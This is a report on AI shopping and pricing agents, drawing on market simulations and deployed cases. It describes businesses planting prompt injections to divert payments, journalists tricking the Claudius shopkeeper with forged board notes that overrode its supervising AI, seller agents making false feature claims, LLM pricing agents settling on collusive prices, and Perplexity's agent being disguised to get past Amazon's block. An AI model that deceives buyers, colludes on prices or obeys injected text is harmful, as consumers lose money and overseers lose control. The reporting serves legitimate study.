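| Model | "Best-selling", over 10,000 customers | "#1 best-selling", over 100,000 customers | Recommended by experts | "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Jev | 2.0% | 15.4% | 1.5% | 0% |

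Jev gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. Some of these premiums could be reasonable, because a product's popularity is evidence that it is good. The premium in the last column is harder to justify, because the other product's description stated the same fact in different words (one buyer in ten returned it), and GPT-4o would still pay 22% more.

Most of these models are old, and the test forced them to choose between two nearly identical products. An agent that could search more widely might find a third machine cheaper than both. The low figures for Claude Sonnet partly reflect its strong response to price, so they do not prove that the claims had no effect on it.

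### When every seller rewrites

Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, let all the sellers in a market repeatedly rewrite their listings, using current models on both sides. For the products, they used real software tools that fetch data from Amazon or Instagram, such as a product's price or an account's follower count. They ran every tool on every question in advance, so they knew which tools could answer each question.

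Each market had ten tools, and each tool had an AI seller that could rewrite its description before each of 19 rounds. The seller saw its rivals' descriptions, the previous round's sales and a sample of its own tool's output. Its instructions were to get the tool chosen more often and did not mention honesty. The buyers ran on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and saw only the descriptions.

Sellers came to claim things their tools usually failed to deliver, whichever of the five tested models they ran on. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers did about as well as before. In 11 of the 16 markets with these four models, buyers did better, because longer feature lists helped them identify the good tools.

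With the fifth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied their most successful rivals until the descriptions were nearly the same. In one round, six of the ten descriptions opened with the same sentence. The buyers then chose the first tool on the list 61–79% of the time. On Amazon questions, their success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% they would have got by choosing at random. The best tool's share of customers fell from about 63% to 11%. A database of sellers' contact details, which could not answer any of the questions, won customers because its description called it a source of product data.

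Each round had a fixed number of customers, so the sellers could not increase their combined sales. The exaggeration moved customers from good tools to bad ones and left buyers with fewer answers. It also made position affect choices again, even for models that largely ignored it when the listings were informative.

In shorter reruns, one extra sentence telling the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned kept the exaggeration mild. A company has little reason to add that sentence if exaggeration wins customers. The instruction also may not be enough, since Tang and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which merchants' agents invented product features even when told to be honest.

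The markets had no prices, reviews, brand names or refunds, and all ten sellers in each market used the same model. In a real market, a coffee machine that lacked an advertised milk frother would attract returns and bad reviews, which would limit how long the false claim stayed profitable. Claims that customers cannot easily check, such as how long the machine will last, would be safer for a dishonest seller.

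### Answering first

Even where prices change slowly, answering quickly matters a great deal if customers' agents accept the first acceptable offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found this behaviour in every model tested. In a simulated market built at Microsoft, customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and received offers from them. They accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time and hardly ever took the third, so answering first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as answering third.

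An agent that buys a coffee machine for 95 before another shop offers it for 75 costs its user 20, though taking the first offer does no harm if later ones are no better. The market also produced indirect evidence of harm. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total value customers received fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the extra businesses. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the longer list led agents to approach more unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates its ability.

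If businesses learned that agents behaved this way, they would have reason to invest in faster replies instead of better offers. But an agent provider could remove most of the reward for speed by having its agent wait a minute and compare the offers that had arrived, whereas no single investor could so easily end the speed race between trading firms.

When the search returned the three most suitable businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

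### False claims and hidden instructions

Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses cheat. Some of these put invented awards, false claims of popularity or warnings about rivals in their descriptions. Others used prompt injection, which means planting text meant to make an AI agent disobey its instructions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although a strong prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. A shopper's risk of fraud therefore depends heavily on which model her provider uses, which she may not know.

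These defences worked against crude attacks, but plausible exaggeration is harder to resist. A year later, the buyers in *Toolflation* used much stronger models and still had no way to tell a false list of features from a true one. Warnings do not reliably help either. In *Advertising to Agents*, adding a warning to the agent's instructions changed the behaviour of only one model in five.

Attacks can also leave the attackers worse off. Buecheler and colleagues cite research showing that planted text made commercial AI search assistants promote one seller's product and discredit its competitors. Each seller gained by attacking, but as more of them did so, the assistants recommended all the products less often. Sellers face the same trap as the buyer and seller who both pay for agents, and here shoppers also lose useful recommendations.

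### Fees that are hard to add up

Sellers can also make an accurate contract hard to read. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, an AI buyer chooses between two subscriptions with setup charges, usage fees and credits. Each seller chooses a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and one of three ways to present its fees. It can state them plainly, reorder the clauses, or quote the fees in units that the buyer has to convert. The contract lists every charge, and the presentation does not change what the customer pays.

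The experiment compares two ways to help the buyer. With a calculator, the model turns each contract into a formula, and ordinary software calculates the totals and picks the better deal. With verified totals, the model receives the correct cost of each subscription but chooses the deal itself. Across all combinations of markup and presentation, the calculator system picked the better deal 84.0% of the time, while the model with verified totals did so 68.6% of the time.

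The ranking reverses when the sellers choose their markups and presentations to suit the buyer. Among the combinations that neither seller would want to abandon, those worst for consumers give a consumer surplus of 32.9 with the calculator and 53.1 with verified totals, in the simulation's currency.

The calculator system's remaining mistakes are profitable for sellers. In one case, the first contract cost 166.8 for services worth 288, and the second cost 288 for services worth 348. The first was better, with a gain of 121.2 against 60. The model did the arithmetic correctly but left charges out of its formulas, so it got total costs of 129 and 162, which made the second contract look better.

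Reordering the clauses made such mistakes profitable for sellers. Against a rival with a markup of 4 and reordered clauses, a seller with the same markup earned 17.7 on average if it stated its fees plainly and 28.2 if it also reordered its clauses. If the seller with reordered clauses had cut its markup to zero, its profit would have fallen from 28.2 to 20.4. With verified totals, a seller that stated its fees plainly earned more by cutting its markup, 34.2 instead of 31.9. The buyers in that case made more mistakes, but their mistakes did not keep high prices profitable in the same way.

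The paper also tests each kind of help against sellers that had adapted to the other. The buyer's average gain on 16 new sets of contracts was:

| | Sellers adapted to calculators | Sellers adapted to verified totals |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer uses a calculator** | 26.5 | 49.8 |
| **Buyer sees verified totals** | 21.0 | 52.0 |

A shopper's own choice of tool changes her gain by 2 to 6, while the sellers' strategy changes it by 23 or more. If everyone else uses a calculator, she gains the most by using one too. She cannot reach the better outcome alone, because sellers will not rewrite their contracts for one customer. A large agent provider might be able to reach it, since sellers would have to respond to millions of users at once.

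The result shows that such a reversal can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it would. When the researcher repeatedly resampled the contracts and recalculated the sellers' strategies, the difference between the two kinds of help ranged from 13.3 in favour of the calculator to 33.8 in favour of verified totals. The researcher calculated the sellers' responses rather than observing real sellers adapt. The buyer was a small model, Qwen3-8B. A stronger model might write the formulas correctly, and sellers would gain nothing from complexity if the buyer never made mistakes. The verified totals were free and always right, but in a real market somebody would have to produce them and keep them current.

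### Prices set by AI agents

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and his co-authors simulated sellers whose programs, like some of the early pricebots, learned by trial and error which prices were most profitable. The programs settled on prices above the level that competition would normally produce. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs too, then gradually returned to the high price. Nobody had programmed them to punish a rival, and they could not communicate. Later studies found that the result depended on how the programs experimented with prices and on the structure of the market.

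Language models can reach such prices much faster. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested a market in which sellers offer the same product and the cheapest gets every customer. This should be close to the best case for buyers, and most of the older learning programs in the study did bring prices down near cost, though some took millions of rounds.

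When sellers used language models, the outcome depended on how they used them. In one setup, the model set a new price every round after reading the full record of its own and its rival's past prices. When two such agents competed, prices stayed high and consumers got only 15% of the available gain. In another setup, the model saw only a summary of its own results and updated its pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds, and consumers got 95%. For the coffee machine that costs 60 and is worth 100, those shares correspond to prices of 94 and 62.

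Bichler and colleagues changed one part of the setup at a time in a market with differentiated products. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full record with a summary, roughly halved how far prices rose above the competitive level. Changing the format in which the model gave its price made little difference. Agents with the full record often wrote that undercutting a rival now would provoke lower prices later. Such notes may not reveal how a model reaches its decisions, but they fit what the agents did.

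However, hiding rivals' prices does not guarantee competition. In one run, an agent that saw all prices faced one that didn't. The second agent learned from its own sales that it could charge more. The first kept returning to a high price, and the second followed a little below it. Prices averaged less than when both agents saw everything, but stayed well above the competitive level. A single run shows only that this pattern is possible.

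Sellers may adopt such agents even when the agents do not raise prices. A language model of the second type earned 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit against several older learning programs, mainly by undercutting rivals that adapted slowly. That advantage disappears once rivals buy language models too, and consumers then pay either 62 or 94, depending on how each seller has set up its agent. As with the German petrol stations, comparing sellers does little to help consumers when both charge the high price.

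In all these markets, a formula represents the buyers. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) uses AI agents on both sides. Ten simulated households sold spare solar power to ten others in 100 daily auctions. Buyers could always get power from the grid for 20 cents a unit, and sellers could always sell to the grid for 10. In theory, the two sides should have settled on 15 cents.

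When every household's agent ran on the same model, GPT-5 mini, the price rose from about 14 cents to about 18 and was still rising when the simulation ended. A buyer's saving compared with the grid fell from 6 cents to 2, while a seller's gain rose from 4 to 8. When every household used a simpler learning program instead, the price settled at about 16.5 cents.

Lotfi and colleagues explain that buyers kept accepting higher prices because 18 cents was still better than 20. This explanation is incomplete, because sellers had the same reason to accept lower prices (12 cents would have been better than 10) and did not give way. Still, the result shows that giving both sides the same model, with no capability gap, does not ensure an equal split.

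### When the marketplace adapts too

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a marketplace and six sellers that each learn by trial and error, without communicating. The marketplace chooses how much weight to give sellers' payments when it ranks products, and which products get a badge. The sellers choose how much to pay and how aggressively to tailor their product descriptions to AI shoppers.

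| Who adapts | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Marketplace only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

When only the sellers adapt, the marketplace still ranks products by quality. Better products earn more per sale in the model, so their sellers can spend more on persuasive descriptions, which steer AI shoppers towards them. When the marketplace learns to rank by payment, sellers of worse products can buy the top places, where the AI shopper is most likely to choose their products. The worst product's share of sales rises from 5.5% to 18.6%. Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion" because the marketplace and the sellers exploit the same bias without agreeing to.

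Position bias accounts for most of the harm, reducing consumer surplus by 29.4% when it is the shopper's only bias. When Affonso replaces the shopper with one that considers only price and quality, nearly all the extra harm from the two sides adapting together disappears. Even if people review the agent's choices and override half of them, they still lose 15% of their surplus.

The shopper is a formula rather than a working AI model, and the size of these effects depends on how much weight the formula gives to a listing's position. Affonso based the formula largely on the 2025 results from Allouah and colleagues, and it gives position about eight to ten times as much influence as differences in quality and price. That is probably too much for the best current agents when listings are informative. But position could become that important again if sellers make their descriptions alike, as the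 Gemini sellers did.

Agent providers can partly remedy this by having the agent shuffle the list of products before the model sees it. The model may still favour whatever comes first, but a seller can no longer buy that position. Shuffling doesn't help if the marketplace leaves good products off the list, and it discards whatever useful information the ranking contained.

Affonso's marketplace also has less reason to treat customers well than a real one. It earns money only from sellers' payments for position, and customers never leave, however bad the recommendations. Amazon and Walmart also profit from the goods they sell and from customers who return. But the two companies' experiments on real shoppers could reveal an agent's weaknesses faster than the simple trial and error in Affonso's model.

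Simulations can show that a tactic would be profitable under stated conditions, but not how many real sellers would use it or how soon. The simulated sellers risked no lawsuits and had no reputation to protect. They also could not make the product itself worse, which sellers on Pricewatch did.

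## What deployed shopping agents and pricing systems have done

Retailers rarely publish their pricing experiments, so outsiders have had to detect them by shopping in groups. The best-known attempt involved Instacart, an American grocery delivery service.

### Five prices for the same eggs

In September 2025, volunteers opened Instacart at the same time, filled their baskets with the same 18 to 20 items from the same store, and took screenshots of the prices without buying anything. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes the tests, which the advocacy group ran with Consumer Reports and the non-profit newsroom More Perfect Union. The analysis covers only 193 of the 437 participants because many sent incomplete or incorrect screenshots.

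About three quarters of the items had more than one price. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Where an item's price varied, the highest price averaged 13% more than the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Basket totals varied by about 7%. Sometimes only the advertised discount differed. Every shopper at one store saw ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. An agent looking for the biggest discount would have rated the same bottle differently for different users.

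The researchers checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart explained who paid more, and found no meaningful pattern. This fits Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to groups at random, showed some slightly higher prices and others slightly lower ones, and used no personal data to set them. The study provides no evidence of personalised prices, though a sample of 193 could miss a weak pattern.

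The groups estimated that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. Instacart called this "completely wrong". The estimate is too high for random tests, because it compares always getting the most expensive basket with always getting the cheapest. At a Target in Ohio, 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals and only 13% saw the highest. A household reassigned at random on each visit there would pay, on average, about 2% more than the lowest total. The figure would be higher at a Safeway in Seattle, where only 8% of shoppers got the lowest total. Neither calculation shows what the groceries would have cost without the tests.

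The sellers' gain is also uncertain. Instacart, the vendor of the pricing software Eversight, advertised that it could raise a grocer's sales by 1–3% and the profit on each additional sale by 2–5%. Instacart also said that retailers control their own prices, but it made an exception for Target, where it added its own charge to the store's public prices and was testing how large that charge should be.

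Instacart ended all its item price tests on 22 December 2025, about two weeks after the study came out. The company had offered them to retailers since 2023, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

A few days earlier, Instacart had agreed to refund customers $60 million to settle a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case. The FTC had accused the company of advertising "free delivery" while charging a mandatory service fee, hiding the refund option, and enrolling people in paid memberships without proper consent. Instacart denied wrongdoing. The case was not about the price tests, but PPC Land reported at the time that the FTC was investigating Eversight separately.

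A single shopper's agent could not easily have detected these tests, because it would have seen only one price for the eggs, though it could have compared that price with another shop's. A provider with thousands of users at the same store could have noticed the five different prices if it was willing to pool what their agents saw.

### Evidence of personal prices

Researchers have found companies charging different customers different prices, though usually in simple ways. In 2014, a team at Northeastern University compared what real people and test accounts saw on 16 large retail and travel websites. Nine of the sites varied prices or the order of products between users. Some gave lower prices to people who had logged in or were using a phone, and others ran random tests, as Instacart later did.

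A field experiment at ZipRecruiter, a US job-listing site, comes closer to measuring what personal pricing does to buyers. The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra had the company quote new customers random prices. They used the results to predict how much each kind of customer would pay, based on their answers to a sign-up form, and then tested the tailored prices on other customers. In their 2023 paper, they estimated that personal prices would earn the company 19% more than the best single price. Customers as a group would lose, although more than 60% of them would pay less. This matches the example of the two coffee-machine buyers, but ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses looking for staff rather than households.

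Most evidence about today's large consumer companies concerns what they could do or plan to do. Groundwork Collaborative's *Statement From Groundwork’s Lindsay Owens on FTC’s Personalized Pricing Inquiry* (2026) cites patents and technology that could let Walmart personalise prices, and Delta's plan to use AI pricing on 20% of its domestic flights. Neither shows that two customers paid different prices because of their personal data. In Britain, the Bank of England's *This time it's personal* describes personalised pricing as widespread in every sector but still mostly simple.

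The FTC may provide better evidence. In October 2026 it ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart to disclose the data and tools they use to set prices. The companies have 45 days to respond, and the commission has made no findings against any of them (James 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). Its earlier inquiry covered pricing consultants, not the companies that use their tools.

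### Uber's fares and drivers' pay

Uber's software sets both what a passenger pays and what the driver earns, and neither person can see how it set the other's amount. In Britain, Uber used to keep a fixed 25% of each fare, but in 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which lets its share vary from trip to trip.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied the change in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. They helped drivers use their legal right to request their own data, and collected records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers. Counting time spent waiting for passengers, the drivers' average pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06 an hour after the change, adjusted for inflation and before costs such as fuel. Without waiting time, which Uber prefers to exclude, it fell only from £37.01 to £35.91, so much of the loss came from longer waits.

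Uber's share of fares rose from 25% to a median of 29% per driver, while the mean stayed at 25%. On some trips it kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It tended to take a larger percentage of expensive fares, so averaging the percentages understates its share of the total. For example, if Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%.

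Uber told the BBC that it did "not recognise the figures" (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). The company said its average weekly share had been stable for several years and that drivers see what they will earn before they accept a trip. The stable mean is consistent with Uber's claim about its average share. Uber also calculates its share differently, leaving out passenger discounts and charges such as tolls.

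Of 114 drivers with records from both the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The study does not establish that the pricing software caused the fall in pay, because Binns and colleagues could not separate its effect from changes in passenger demand or the number of drivers. The volunteers may also have been unhappier with Uber than most drivers. The records are much stronger evidence about how Uber divides fares. They show that a company can keep a larger share of an expensive sale without changing the average percentage it reports.

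### The first price an AI search shows

Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in conversation, often lists a different shop's offer first than ordinary search does. Productrise, a company that tracks products' visibility on Google, ran the same shopping searches in each on the same days in August 2026. When a product appeared in both, the first price listed for it averaged 21.6% higher in AI Mode, according to PPC Land.

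That average exaggerates the usual difference. The two prices were the same for 62% of matched products. AI Mode was more expensive for 26%, typically by 22%, and cheaper for 12%, typically by 8%. A few extreme mismatches, such as a used item matched with a new one, raise the average, which would be about 5% if calculated from the typical gaps.

AI Mode put a different seller first than ordinary search did for half of the matched products, so these results do not show that sellers charge AI users more. Shoppers could still click through to a list of sellers, some of them cheaper, but an agent that bought the first offer would pay the difference. AI Mode also showed fewer alternatives, with an average of 3.9 products per response compared with 27.8 in ordinary search.

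Productrise sells services to companies that want to appear in these results, and Google has not verified Productrise's figures, according to Search Engine Journal. The data also cannot show whether the more expensive seller offered faster delivery or a better return policy.

### Comparing with AI, buying without it

People are far more willing to use AI to find products than to let it buy them. Schrager cites a September 2026 survey in which about 70% of shoppers had used an AI assistant to find bargains. She does not name the survey, and the figure covers anything from a single question to regular use. According to *AI shopping agents are reaching retailers, but consumers are reluctant* (Sandle, 2026), figures from Black Friday 2026 suggest that it is much harder to persuade people to let AI complete a purchase.

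Holiday sales reports can make AI's role look larger than it is. Adobe, whose software measures traffic to retail websites, reported that visits from AI services on Black Friday 2025 rose 805% from the year before, but growth from a small base is a poor measure of total sales. Salesforce credited AI with influencing $67 billion of sales worldwide around the same holiday. Its definition included recommendations and customer service from retailers' own software, so a sale could count even if the shopper never used an assistant.

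The marketing researchers Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze examined 973 online shops over the year to July 2025 and found about 50,000 purchases by people who had arrived from ChatGPT, compared with 164 million through other channels. The ChatGPT users still bought the products themselves, and the data predate Muse and Dots. The ChatGPT figure also excludes people who asked ChatGPT for advice and later went directly to the shop.

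Shops make it difficult for agents to buy, and some block them. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software that identified itself as automated could shop at merchants' websites. At 105 of 555 sites, the software could not read even the home page. This happened at 43% of travel sites, the highest rate of any category, and at 29% of retail sites.

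Even when the software could get into a store's site, it often could not establish the full price of a purchase. It did so at only 18 of 330 merchants with an online store, partly because it could not gather enough evidence from most of the sites. It collected enough to rank 115 of them, and even if all 18 were in that group, they would be only about one in six. One resort listed a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but did not mention tax, so an agent with a fixed budget could not tell whether a stay would fit within it.

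This limits how well agents can avoid hidden fees. An agent that reads every clause will still miss a charge that the site doesn't show until checkout, though it might find the charge if it can start the checkout. The sites in the test belonged to named clients of two payment processors and were not a random sample. An agent working in its user's own browser might also get further, because it looks like an ordinary visitor.

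One large AI assistant scaled back purchases inside its chats in March 2026 and sent users to merchants' own checkouts instead, according to de Valois-Franklin and colleagues. Low use of AI for buying may therefore be due to obstacles at the checkout as well as shoppers' caution.

### Sellers' agents that customers outwitted

Firms' agents have sometimes lost badly to people with no AI of their own. In late 2025 Anthropic put an AI shopkeeper called Claudius in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where nearly 70 journalists dealt with it over Slack. They twice persuaded it to cut every price to zero, first by appealing to its "communist roots" and then with forged notes from a board meeting. The notes suspended the authority of a second AI that supervised the shop.

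Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. It ended more than $1,000 in debt, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), which cites the Journal's reporting. The losses are a poor guide to what an ordinary retailer should expect, because the journalists were trying to make the shop fail and newer models may resist such tricks better.

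How much a seller loses depends on what its agent is allowed to do. In 2023 a chatbot at a Chevrolet dealership in California agreed to sell a large SUV for $1. The chatbot could not complete a sale, and the dealership did not hand over the car. Claudius had more authority than the chatbot, since it set prices and ordered stock itself.

A chatbot's promise can also cost a company money even when the chatbot has no power to grant what it promises. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. He had relied on the chatbot's answer in good faith, but a user whose personal agent forged board minutes to get a discount could be accused of fraud.

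### Insurance denials and AI-written appeals

Insurers and patients already use AI in disputes over health insurance in the United States. In a 2025 survey by state insurance regulators, 84% of health insurers said they used AI or machine learning in some part of their business. Patients can use services such as Fight Health Insurance and Claimable to draft appeals when an insurer refuses to pay.

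Automation lets an insurer refuse claims very quickly. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the program was simple sorting software and not AI. US Senate investigators found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing suggests a link but does not prove that automation caused the increase.

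KFF, a health policy research organisation, has published figures on denials and appeals in 2023, before AI-written appeals were widely available. The first row of the table covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. The second covers Medicare Advantage, private insurance mainly for older people that the government helps fund:

| Type of insurance | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won, at least in part |
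|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov plans | 19% of claims from providers in the plan's network | Less than 1% | 44% |
| Medicare Advantage | 6.4% of requests for approval before treatment | 11.7% | 81.7% |

Few people appeal denials, even though those who do often win. Out of 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials, patients or their doctors appealed 117 and won about 96. If appealing were easier and people appealed 500 of those denials, 250 would be reversed even if only half the appeals succeeded. The success rate would probably fall, because people are now more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

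A patient who gets a treatment the plan should have covered gains something valuable, even if the insurer loses the same amount of money. Insurers might respond by refusing fewer valid claims. But they might also demand more documents or use AI to reject appeals faster, and then both sides would be paying for software to argue over claims.

Claimable says that about 80% of its appeals succeed. This does not show how much its AI helps, because patients in Medicare Advantage already won about as often without it. In HealthCare.gov plans, where 44% of appeals succeed, Claimable's rate would be a large improvement, but its customers may have had stronger cases than the average patient. Measuring the AI's effect would require comparing similar patients with similar denials, only some of whom used it.

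### How much agents save their users

The same problem affects claims about savings on cars, phone bills and medical charges. In 2022 the founder of DoNotPay, a US consumer service, demonstrated a chatbot that negotiated $120 a year off an internet bill. One success does not show what the average customer would save. Suppose a company's agent negotiates bills for ten customers and saves four of them $120 each, and the company takes 40% of each saving as its fee. The company could truthfully advertise a saving of $120 per successful negotiation, but the ten customers would keep an average of $28.80 each. Some of the four might have got the same discount by phoning the provider themselves.

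DoNotPay's other claims show why independent tests matter. The company called its service "the world's first robot lawyer", but the FTC alleged that it never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer. In a settlement that became final in 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The case concerned legal services and did not assess how much DoNotPay saved customers on bills.

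There is better evidence that asking for a lower price can work. In a 2024 study of US patients with medical bills they disputed or could not afford, Erin Duffy and colleagues found that about three in five of those who tried to negotiate got a lower price. Many people never contacted the billing office, and an agent could help them by making the call, even if it negotiated no better than they would have. However, the people who never called might have had weaker cases than those who chose to negotiate.

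Evidence from deployed systems shows how some companies have set prices and how many people have tried AI for shopping. There is much less evidence on whether agents leave people better off, because few studies compare similar consumers with and without them. People who install Muse may already have been keener bargain hunters, so they might have had lower bills than other people even without the agent.

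Researchers could get a better answer by studying agents that companies release in stages, as OpenAI did with Dots. They could compare renewal prices for the same insurance or phone contract between people who had just gained access and people still without it. If prices fell faster for those with access, the agents would be a likely cause. Brown and Goolsbee used a similar comparison to estimate how much the first insurance websites saved their users.

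## Whether stores must admit shopping agents, and whom the agents serve

An agent can save its user money only at shops that let it in. In the 2025 haggling simulation, replacing a weak buyer's agent with a strong one would have saved at most about 1.50 on a coffee machine priced at 75. If a shop that blocks the agent sells the machine for 70 and the next cheapest shop charges 75, the block costs the user 5. A company that provides an agent and earns money from sellers can cause the same loss by having the agent leave out the cheaper machine.

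### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading case on access concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), when the assistant is used on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

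Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. According to Amazon's complaint, described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it.

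Amazon sued that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It accused Perplexity of secretly entering customers' accounts and disguising automated activity as human browsing, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. She ordered the company to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected, as the legal publisher Mondaq reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order during the appeal.

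On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the order. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" as a person. They concluded that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, the user was the person accessing the store. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make it a crime to use such a browser. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 10 September the court refused to rehear the case.

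The ruling may protect Comet better than it protects the most widely used agents. Muse and Dots run on cloud computers, so the provider's system contacts the shop. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might reach a different result for an agent built that way.

### What the courts have not decided

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claims, which continue in the lower court. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court did not consider whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had shown the $5,000 loss that the law requires. The court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and in a footnote it preserved Amazon's right to restrict access through its terms of service.

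Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, had probably not broken the hacking law. The lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a permanent injunction and a $500,000 judgment. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat RMG, a company that supplied ticket-buying software to brokers, on several legal grounds.

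Amazon's customers have agreed to its terms, but an agent provider may not have. If the user is the one who accesses the store, she may also be the one who breaks the contract. Amazon could close her account without suing anyone.

Amazon has since relied more on its terms. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a message saying that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions customers had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. Amazon accused Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that was contradicted by evidence from its own servers. Because the August ruling depended on how Comet works, new evidence on that point could matter.

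### Security, control and advertising

Amazon's strongest argument is about security. An agent inside a customer's account can see addresses and past orders and may be able to spend money. If something goes wrong, Amazon has to deal with the customer. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter to Perplexity that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. In its request for a rehearing, Amazon argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

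Amazon also claims the right to decide who sells through its store. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which need to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The letter adds that Comet gave customers worse service, for example by not offering to add a product to a delivery already on its way.

Perplexity's best argument is that customers already have permission to shop in their own accounts and should be free to choose what software they use to do it. The digital-rights group EFF supported Perplexity in court, arguing that users operate the assistant and Perplexity itself does not access the site. If a store could bring a hacking case over a program just by first sending a letter objecting to it, it could also threaten the makers of price-comparison extensions.

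Perplexity also says Amazon is protecting its advertising. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Even a secure agent threatens that income if it ignores sponsored products.

Security is a good reason for Amazon to require agents to identify themselves, and Perplexity made fraud harder to investigate by disguising its agent. Security is a weaker reason to exclude every outside agent, since Amazon could let identified agents search and require the customer to confirm any purchase. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself, but it also asked Meta to leave its store out altogether. Companies have little reason to identify their agents if doing so gets the agents blocked.

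In January 2026, small retailers made a similar complaint about Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other retailers' websites for Amazon customers. They said Amazon had listed their products without asking. Amazon said they could opt out, and it wants Meta to give Amazon the same choice.

### Why some retailers block and others admit

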